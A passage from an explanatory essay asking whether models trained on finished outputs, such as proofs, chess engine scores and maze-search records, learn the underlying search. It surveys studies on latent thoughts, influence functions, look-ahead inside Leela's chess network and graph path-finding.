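$$q\to z_1\to\dots\to z_K\to(s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

The $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are latent thoughts, meaning everything the solver considered that did not reach the page, such as drawings, special cases and abandoned ideas. The solver writes the steps and the answer only after these thoughts, as a single worked-out whole. The corresponding formula is

$$p_{\text{data}}(a,s_1,\dots,s_n\mid q)\propto\int p_{\text{data}}(a,s_1,\dots,s_n\mid z_1,\dots,z_K,q)\prod_{t=1}^{K}p_{\text{data}}(z_t\mid z_{<t},q)\,dZ$$

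$Z$ is now the whole sequence of thoughts. The first factor is the probability of the finished solution given those thoughts, and the integral sums over every sequence of thoughts the solver might have had. In the windmill problem, someone who has thought of the constant count can write the proof without much trouble. The difficulty is in the thoughts, which are missing from the training data because it contains only $q$, $S$ and $a$.

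Xiang and colleagues say that the process behind such a solution does not run from left to right. Their claim is about how people found the solution. A perfect left-to-right predictor of windmill proofs still exists mathematically, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities. But to give the first line its correct probability, the predictor would have to account for all the thoughts that could lead to that line, which may take as much computation as solving the problem.

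They support this with results on HARP, a set of school competition problems. Apart from OpenAI's o1 series, the models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones. The o1 models did much better, and their lead over most other models grew as the problems got harder. One would expect a system that has learned what finished solutions look like to write solutions of human length. However, length doesn't measure the computation inside a forward pass, and problems that take people longer are hard in other ways too.

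### Does prediction demand the missing search?

The same gap can support the opposite expectation. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. In one of his examples, each line of a list gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer can pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor that has seen only 8633 has to factor it. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, would succeed at the 24th attempt. If the line were 89, 97, 8633, the predictor would only have to multiply the first two numbers to predict the third.

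A proof that opens with its cleverest choice resembles the first version of that line. Yudkowsky also points to text that people wrote over hours or days, which a model has to predict one token at a time, with a limited number of layers for each. On this view, the thoughts missing from a proof do not limit what a model can learn. The model would have to make up for them with its own computation to predict the proof well, and doing so would lower its loss.

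Some commenters under the post objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human, since many human tasks also have no upper limit at human ability. The narrower claim that held up in this exchange is that next-token loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This is correct, and it answers anyone who thinks a model cannot in principle surpass the writers of its training text.

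Training won't necessarily produce the improvement. Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT won't manage large primes, and another of his examples shows why training can fall short. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and, if the function is good, practically impossible to reverse. Training on a list of codes, each followed by its original text, would reward any model that could reverse the function. But training improves a network through small changes that each reduce the loss, and a good hash function offers no partial successes to build on.

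The windmill proof lies somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that a model gives the key idea a probability of one in a thousand. This adds about 6.9 to the loss, in a proof of perhaps 300 tokens. The model could lower the loss by the same amount by improving its predictions of the other tokens by about 0.023 each, and much of that improvement requires only familiarity with mathematical prose. Further training may eventually make the key idea more probable, but a memorised proof or a heuristic learned from other proofs would lower the loss as much as a search would. Sanderson and Verma explain that the solution rests on an *invariant*, a quantity that stays constant while other things change, and that invariants occur throughout mathematics and physics. A model that tends to try one when a problem describes an endless process would give the proof's first line a higher probability without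 having compared it with any alternative.

The argument from prediction is therefore strongest when a general computation lowers the loss across many different texts, can develop gradually and fits within the network. Simple arithmetic meets these conditions. The ability to find an original idea for one contest problem may not meet them, unless it also helps to predict much other text. Yudkowsky himself would be surprised if a model that learned to predict well did so by thinking as humans do.

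### How much of the process people write down

Xiang and colleagues say that the windmill solution is widely available online, but that there is "little to no discussion" of how the common approaches fail. However, this problem does have a long discussion, which began on 19 July 2011, when the mathematician Terence Tao invited anyone to help solve it in the comments of a blog (*Minipolymath3 project*, Tao 2011). He asked participants to post even inconclusive thoughts and not to look up the answer.

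Several participants tried to use the convex hull, the polygon formed by the outermost points, or to remove one such polygon after another. Others treated the points as a network and looked for a closed route, or tried to add points one at a time. One participant who tried adding points wrote out the cases and admitted having trouble with the last. Another thought the problem was impossible for a triangle with a point in the middle, until other participants explained that the line extends in both directions from the pivot.

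At 8:27 pm, 27 minutes after the start, someone suggested that a line can always split the points into two nearly equal sets. Another participant agreed and asked, "How could this help us?" Twenty minutes later, Justin Smith noticed that the number of points on each side seemed to stay constant. At 9:13, someone posted an apparent counterexample, which a participant later showed relied on a miscount. At 9:14, 74 minutes after the start, a participant called Garf solved the problem by combining the equal split with half a turn of the line. The equal split is the first line of the proof, and it took the participants 47 minutes to find a use for it.

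Training on this thread would expose a model to failed attempts, corrections and an idea whose purpose became clear only later. Some of the process is still missing, because each comment is itself a small product of reasoning and nobody recorded how Smith came to count the points. Comments are also out of chronological order, because replies appear beneath the comments they answer. Anyone reading down the page reaches the solution before an onion-layer proposal posted 47 minutes earlier.

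Other kinds of text preserve different parts of the process. The version history of a program shows what its author replaced, but often not why. A draft shows an earlier form of an argument, but not the ideas the writer rejected before writing anything down. Teachers also write accounts of how one might find a solution. Sanderson and Verma start with two points, then three, then four, and notice that a line which starts in the middle tends to stay there. They already knew the answer, so they could leave out most of the dead ends, but readers can still learn from them a way to start on unfamiliar problems. Human text therefore contains some of the reasoning process as well as its products, though for most difficult proofs a reader will find much less than Tao's thread provides. The windmill problem may also have attracted more public discussion than most because it is famous.

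### Procedures learned from many documents

Researchers can also start from a model's answers and ask which training texts influenced them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models by the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ideally, one would remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changed. Since this is far too expensive, they estimated the effect with an *influence function*:

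$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{T}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

Here $x$ is the document, $\theta^*$ denotes the trained weights, and $f$ can be the log-probability of the model's answer. The last term describes how training on the document would push the weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. The first term converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the answer's probability.

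Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each of two language models. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points or simple linear equations. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. At least some of the missing answers were elsewhere in the sample, since a search of part of it found answers to individual steps of 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents that were not among the most influential.

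The influential documents for reasoning questions often demonstrated the method. A formula or code for calculating slopes appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one question also tended to influence others that required the same method with different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Texts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as their share of the training data would predict.

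These results are good evidence against the view that the models simply looked up stored answers, but they are less conclusive about how the models worked instead. The sample was a small part of the training data, so it may have missed rarer and more influential documents. The calculation also left out later fine-tuning and the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Some of the correlation came from how the steps were formatted.

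The tasks that Ruis and colleagues tested belong to the class that Xiang and colleagues call easy. Finding the slope through (1, 2) and (4, 11) means calculating (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3, which requires no search. A model that learns this formula from many examples has acquired a procedure that works on new numbers, which is more than copying a product. But Ruis and colleagues did not test whether a model can find a procedure that no text supplies, as the windmill problem requires.

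### Reconstructing the thoughts behind a text

A model may be able to infer the thoughts that a text leaves out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They gave GPT-4o-mini a passage and the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the earlier text to the passage. They then trained TinyLlama, a much smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages and the inferred thoughts. They put the thoughts sometimes before a passage and sometimes after it, so the model learned both to predict text from thoughts and to infer thoughts from text.

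GPT-4o-mini added about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts to the original 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Every version of the small model was allotted up to 8 billion tokens of training, but training on repeated raw text was stopped early. The table shows the share of problems each version then solved on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
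|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% |
| 8 billion tokens of different original pages | 11.18% | 13.27% |
| Pages rewritten by GPT-4o-mini with reasoning steps | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.38% | 33.59% |

The model trained with inferred thoughts outperformed one trained on almost 17 times as much original text. Some of this advantage must come from the knowledge of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. The rewritten pages partly control for that, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote them and included reasoning. The remaining difference suggests that it helps to connect a thought to the particular passage it explains.

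Ruan and colleagues also let the small model generate its own thoughts after a start with some from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage $X$ it produced four candidate thoughts $Z$ and gave each a weight of

$$w=\frac{p(Z,X)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

where $p(Z,X)$ is the probability that the model gives the thought and the passage together, and $q(Z\mid X)$ is the probability of producing that thought after seeing the passage. The weight favours simple thoughts that make the passage likely. They picked one candidate at random in proportion to these weights, trained a new model on the results and repeated the procedure. Performance on MATH improved for three rounds, so the model did get something from the text that it had not got by reading it directly.

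However, a model that infers a thought in this way already knows what comes next. Ruan and colleagues describe the thoughts from GPT-4o-mini as clean and consistent, and their printed example from a maths problem goes straight to the solution. For the windmill problem, such a method could usefully explain that equal halves matter because the count stays constant. It would be unlikely to include the onion layers or the half hour in which nobody saw the point of dividing the set. The experiment therefore supports the claim that finished text omits something valuable to a learner, but the inferred thoughts mostly restore the justification for each step, not the search that led there.

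### Olympiad results in 2026

Models can now solve new problems of this kind. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote) said that their models had earned full marks on that year's Olympiad, which seven of the 666 human contestants also did. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions. An investor reported that four other models also scored 42 out of 42 when he gave them the problems. A year earlier, the best results from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

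Models probably did not get perfect scores on newly public problems by recalling stored proofs. But developers also train models with reinforcement learning and on traces written by other models, and a model may work through many failed ideas before it submits a proof. Any of these could supply the search that written proofs leave out. Measuring how much imitation contributes would require testing a model trained only on human writing on new problems.

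## Chess networks trained on the choices of a search program

Chess allows a more controlled experiment than written proofs do. Models trained on proofs have usually learned from much else as well, and nobody knows exactly what the people who wrote the proofs considered. In chess, researchers can train a neural network only on the output of an engine whose search procedure is public. The network gets positions with the engine's scores or preferred moves, but none of the lines of play the engine examined. If the trained network searches, it can't have copied the search from a written record.

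### Learning Stockfish's scores

Stockfish, a leading chess engine, explores possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a network can replace. "Amortized" planning means doing the computation for planning in advance, during training.

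They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Stockfish 16 had 50 milliseconds to score each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken 24 years if the program had worked through them one at a time. A standard formula converts a score of $c$ hundredths of a pawn into a percentage chance of winning:

$$w=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368c}}$$

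An advantage worth one pawn corresponds to a winning chance of about 59%. The network received a position and a move, and predicted which of 128 equal ranges the winning chance fell into. During play, a simple program ran the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picked the move with the best prediction. The program therefore compared the immediate moves outside the network, but the network had to supply the value of each move, which depends on what might follow.

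The table compares three sizes of this network with other players. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are chess programs that combine a neural network with a tree search, here limited to 400 simulated lines per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found the whole sequence of winning moves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
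| Network with 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. It can't have looked up the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. But it was still much weaker than the Stockfish that labelled its data. A player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score $1/(1+10^{d/400})$ of the points, so the network would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

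Ruoss and colleagues report that the network can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because it receives only the current position. In won positions, it could also switch between winning plans without completing any, because the labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetitions, and used Stockfish to choose the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so some of the games involved a little search.

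Tactical mistakes bear more directly on look-ahead, which means representing future moves or positions and using them to choose the present move. The largest network's rating was only 2299 against other programs, and when it lost to them, the cause was usually a single blunder. Blunders can't explain the whole difference from its rating of 2895 against people, because the two groups of opponents have separately calibrated ratings and people resign lost games earlier. In one game, the network strongly favoured capturing a knight with a rook and rated its own side as better, while Stockfish preferred another move and rated the other side as better. By its next turn, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. A player who applied the same judgement to the position one turn ahead could have avoided the mistake.

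Two experiments with small versions of the network suggest that performance was limited by the network rather than by the quality of its labels. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move to produce the labels did not clearly change the share of puzzles solved. Extra layers could in principle let a network look further ahead, but with the total number of parameters held fixed, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. This is weak evidence against a layer-by-layer search, since the deeper networks also had narrower layers and may have been harder to train.

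Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on later Leela networks, also describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm. The experiment shows that a network can approximate the algorithm's results on new positions, but not that it reaches them by similar steps, because a large set of accurate heuristics would play equally well. In the table, adding search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, which also suggests that a network this strong still lacks much of what search provides.

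A network's strength also depends on which product of the search it copies. Unlike a finished proof, scores for every legal move include information about the options Stockfish rejected. A small network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy only Stockfish's best move was about 250 rating points weaker than one trained on the same number of scored moves. They suspect the difference comes from the information a single best move leaves out.

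### Outplaying the teachers by averaging

A network that plays better than everyone it imitates has not necessarily learned to search. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue the written moves of human games on Lichess. One model learned only from games in which both players were rated 1000 or lower, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

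They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as its probabilities indicate. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. A model that perfectly imitates a group of $k$ players, where player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$, has learned the average

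$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x)$$

Suppose that in a certain position every player finds the one good move 40% of the time and makes each of six blunders 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays that move, because the players choose it most often. The model in effect takes a vote among the players, without examining any future positions.

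Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that reproduces the average can outperform its best teacher at a low temperature but not at a temperature of 1. Their measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average gain in winning chances was only about two percentage points per move, but some positions gained much more, as we'd expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

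If all the players made the same blunder 60% of the time, the vote would always pick it. Averaging therefore requires players who make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 with random errors added. They also stress that their results are not evidence of new solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

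The models' improvement over their teachers can be explained without look-ahead, but the models may still use it. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine the network itself.

### Signs of future moves in Leela's network

Leela's tree search starts each simulation from the current position. It follows moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good results so far, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network estimates who is winning there, and the search uses this estimate to update the average result of every move on the way. Promising moves receive more visits, and the *policy network*, which proposes moves, learns to predict from the position alone how often the search tries each first move. For example, if 280 of 400 simulations began with the same move, the network would learn to give that move a probability of 70%.

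In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It had learned by imitation from tree searches that an earlier model had carried out, rather than from reward alone. They turned off the external search, so the network chose each move in one forward pass. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for a future move at the square where the piece would land.

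Jenner and colleagues first had to find positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed any in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They then kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook checkmates on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

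They then used *activation patching*, a causal intervention that copies activations from one run of the network into another. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They ran the large network on both boards, then ran it again on the original board with the activations of a single square at a single layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the winning move became much less probable, the original activations there had held information that the network needed.

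In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, since it was the only difference between the boards. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network reads off its choice from there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move became unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever unrelated square had the largest effect would have lowered it only to about 37%.

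Jenner and colleagues then traced how this information moves. An *attention head* is a component that carries information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads connect squares in the pattern of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers cut the connections leading from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that match the piece moving there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The same cut in heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece would do on its new square.

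Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move, $t_3$, given that of the first, $t_1$. For each square $y$, the probe calculates

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{T}U^{T}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

where $h_y$ is the network's activation at square $y$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are what the probe learns, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92% of new puzzles. On a network with random weights it managed only 15%, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

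Three different kinds of evidence support this conclusion, which makes it fairly convincing, but it applies to a small and unusual share of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, mostly because the winning side sacrifices a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also say they tested look-ahead only along a single line of play, not whether the network compares several.

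### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Probes could still find some information about the seventh move, which is the winning side's fourth, though much less reliably than for earlier moves. The results depended heavily on which moves landed on the same squares. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent recaptured on the first square and when the line ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer was more active when there was no checkmate.

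This dependence on the type of position can look like a set of specialised heuristics. But the network seemed to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves by similar mechanisms when the squares followed the same pattern, which suggests a more general method than a separate rule for each distance. The evidence of search is weaker for the opponent's moves. Chess search depends on finding the best reply, yet patching the landing square of a reply had no significant direct effect when that square differed from those of the other moves. Probes did find information about the replies, so the network may use it in a way that patching doesn't detect.

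Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, as one would expect if the probability of each first move depends partly on what it leads to. Even so, Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

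### A missed mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4, with a different method that gives a broader view of the candidate moves. They approximated the network's layers with components that break its activity into many *features*, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "own pawn on this square" or "square covered by an opposing rook". They then switched features off to see which ones influenced the probability of each move.

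Researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-ranked moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, or about 13 of each move's 100. When one move scored clearly higher, they shared only 1.63%, or about three features. Features for the same move also influenced each other much more than they influenced features for the other move. The network therefore processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. Its design encourages this, because it calculates each move's score from the activations at only two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands.

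In one position, White could checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen capture. Without search, it would have played the pawn capture and missed the checkmate.

The network had the features needed to recognise the mate. The queen is safe on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects it and Black's rook doesn't cover the square. When Lin and colleagues strongly suppressed three features that carry the bishop's influence to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 0.7%. When they made the network represent h7 as covered by the rook, it fell to 9.3%. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Switching off only the feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect.

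Lin and colleagues think the network gave too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen, and without it the features indicated that the queen was exposed and ought to move. However, directly changing the feature for the queen's protection raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the pawn's effect must have another explanation.

A program that tried each legal move and checked whether the opponent had any legal reply would find this mate without judging whether anything was well defended. Checkmate ends the game, so nothing should outweigh it, but in the network it was evidently one consideration among several. This is strong evidence that the network did not carry out even a reliable one-move search in this position, although it had combined several facts about what would happen on h7.

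One position does not show that the network never looks ahead. Lin and colleagues also found a pathway in another position that matches the look-ahead described by Jenner and colleagues. People who can search also miss mates in one. The network learns to guide a search, which would soon examine a move with a probability of 28.8% and find that it ends the game. If the other two captures also win, the searches in its training data may have done little to train it to prefer the fastest win.

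The parallel pathways partly resemble search, since the network represents several candidates and scores each one. But there is no evidence that the result for one candidate determines what the network evaluates next.

### The five tests, and a game with a different goal

The chess networks pass the test of causal intervention, at least for look-ahead, because changing information about a future move changes the present choice as look-ahead would predict. The tests of step fidelity and effort don't apply because the networks don't write out steps. The closest equivalent of a larger problem is a longer puzzle, where the signs of look-ahead are weaker for moves further ahead.

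Chess networks perform impressively on new positions that resemble ordinary games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested one on very different positions in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They used the data of Ruoss and colleagues to train a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best moves, then tested it on boards with up to 15 white knights. It made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves in only 13.8% of positions. Its knowledge of how the pieces move generalized much better than its ability to choose good moves.

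Chess960 has the same goal as ordinary chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are useless. In a tournament against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960. A program that works out each move by search depends much less on a familiar starting position.

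Another variant, Horde, changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because it plays for checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used a modified version that supports variants. Their network made legal moves about 97% of the time as Black but came last in the tournament. They report that it won 76 of 250 games as Black, but their results table implies that it won 45 as Black and 76 across both colours.

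The network's 45 wins against search programs in Horde don't show that it adapted to the new goal. Its input contains only the board, with no indication that the goal has changed. Capturing undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess and is also what Black needs to do in Horde, so a heuristic learned from ordinary chess can win at Horde too. A variant in which captures are bad would be a harder test.

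None of these studies retargeted a network in the strict sense, because none of the networks takes a goal as an input. Researchers could train such a network by labelling the same positions under several goals, and then test it with a goal that was not in the training data. So far, chess provides good evidence that imitating a search program can produce some look-ahead, but no evidence that it produces a search that can be redirected to a new goal.

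## Mazes and number puzzles: answers compared with recorded search

Each maze or number puzzle has its own goal, so a model that solves them has to take the goal as an input, which none of the chess networks did. A simple program can solve these problems and log each step of its search, so researchers can train one model on the answers and another on the logs, then compare them on new problems.

### One hard choice in a star-shaped graph

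A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by connections called edges. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a graph problem that takes almost no work to solve. Several arms lead outwards from a central node and never branch. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write down the path from the central node to the goal.

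Suppose the arms are 4 → 7 → 1 → 9, 4 → 2 → 8 → 5 and 4 → 6 → 3 → 10, and the goal is 5. The answer is 4, 2, 8, 5. The only difficulty is choosing the right edge out of node 4. Working backwards from 5 avoids that choice, because the only edge into 5 comes from 8, the only edge into 8 from 2, and the only edge into 2 from 4.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two kinds of network, transformers and Mamba, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different numbers on the nodes. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they found the right path about once in $d$ attempts, no better than picking an arm at random.

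The cause is *teacher forcing*, the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Once the model has seen 4 and 2, it can find 8 by looking for the edge that starts at 2, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre.

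With three arms, a model that guesses this node and looks up the others has a loss of about 1.1 for the whole path, all from that one token. To do better on new graphs, it would have to trace the arm back from the goal, and tracing only part of the arm doesn't help. If tracing takes $l$ steps and the network could learn any of $c$ operations for each step, only one of the $c^l$ combinations gives the right node. The model could have learned these steps one at a time from the rest of the answer, but it already predicts the rest using the shortcut.

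Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, even if the goal was elsewhere. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, could solve the problem. The researchers tried hiding the correct earlier nodes during training, so that the model had nothing to look up. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't learn even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also calls this method inconsistent.

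*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that the usual type of language model can in principle represent a solution, so the failure doesn't come from a lack of capacity. Compounding errors don't explain it either, because the model fails at the first real decision, on a kind of problem it has seen many times. The first line of the windmill proof poses a similar difficulty.

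### A search algorithm learned from answers

Different training data can produce a much better result. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to give only the next node on a path to the goal, so there were no later nodes to look up. Their graphs had up to 41 nodes, with one-way edges that never formed a loop. The difficulty of such a graph depends on its look-ahead distance, the number of steps a solver must explore from the start to tell which way leads to the goal.

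In randomly generated graphs this distance was usually one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly at larger distances. The researchers therefore generated graphs in which all distances were equally common and simple heuristics did not work. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these graphs was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested, including stars, where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could only guess the right choice. It was trained on thousands of times as many graphs as those models, including many easy ones, which may have helped it learn the necessary operations in stages.

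To find out how the model did this, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention connections one at a time, then traced which parts of the input the important ones depended on. They found that the model builds a set of reachable nodes for each node. In the star graph, the set for node 2 might initially contain 8, and the set for node 8 might contain 5. The next layer merges them, so that the set for 2 contains both 8 and 5. Because each layer can combine sets from earlier layers, the distance the sets cover can double with every layer. The right move from node 4 is then to the neighbour whose set contains the goal. This algorithm accounted for almost all the examples they examined in the trained models, but did not appear in an untrained one.

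The network extends all paths at once rather than trying one option and using the result to choose the next, so it doesn't search in that sense. But it compares alternatives against a goal given as input, which goes beyond what the chess experiments showed. It learned this from answers alone, since the training labels don't indicate which nodes are reachable.

However, the algorithm became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero for the largest graphs. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, bigger models did not reliably need less training. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might learn to search. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's language models, but they show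 that a practically unlimited supply of well-chosen answers may not be enough to teach a model to search.

### Recorded searches in mazes

A record of the search can replace one hard prediction with many easy ones. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, tested this with breadth-first search, which spreads out from the starting square one step at a time until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. After each step, they saved a map of the squares the search had visited and the moves that had led there. They trained a network to predict each map from the one before it, and finally to read the best move off the last map. If $s$ is the maze, $x_0,\dots,x_L$ are the maps and $a$ is the move, the network learns

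$$p(a,x\mid s)=p(x_0\mid s)\left[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(x_\ell\mid x_{\ell-1})\right]p(a\mid x_L)$$

whereas behaviour cloning learns $p(a\mid s)$ directly.

On new mazes of 32 by 32 squares, the network trained only on moves never reached the goal, although it succeeded almost every time on its training mazes. Yang and colleagues report 100% accuracy after training on at most 40 mazes with procedure cloning, in which the network predicts the squares the search visited and computes its move from them. Learning to predict the visited squares as a side task, without using the prediction to choose the move, helped in smaller mazes but not in the larger ones. The search record was therefore most useful when the network had to compute its move from it.

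Part of this success came from the network's design. It applied the same local rule to every square, and a program ran it repeatedly until the map contained a move for the current position. Both features suit a search that spreads from square to square. In simple video games, where the full search was too complicated to copy, Yang and colleagues recorded only the best line of play, written backwards from its final position. This also worked better than copying moves alone, so a record can help even without the dead ends.

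In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead wrote searches as text and trained transformers to continue that text. They used A\*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of positions it has found but not yet examined. It always examines next the position with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. In a maze, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The table shows their record for a maze of 3 by 3 squares, with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0).

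| Text in the record | What the program does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start: 0 steps taken, an estimated 3 remaining |
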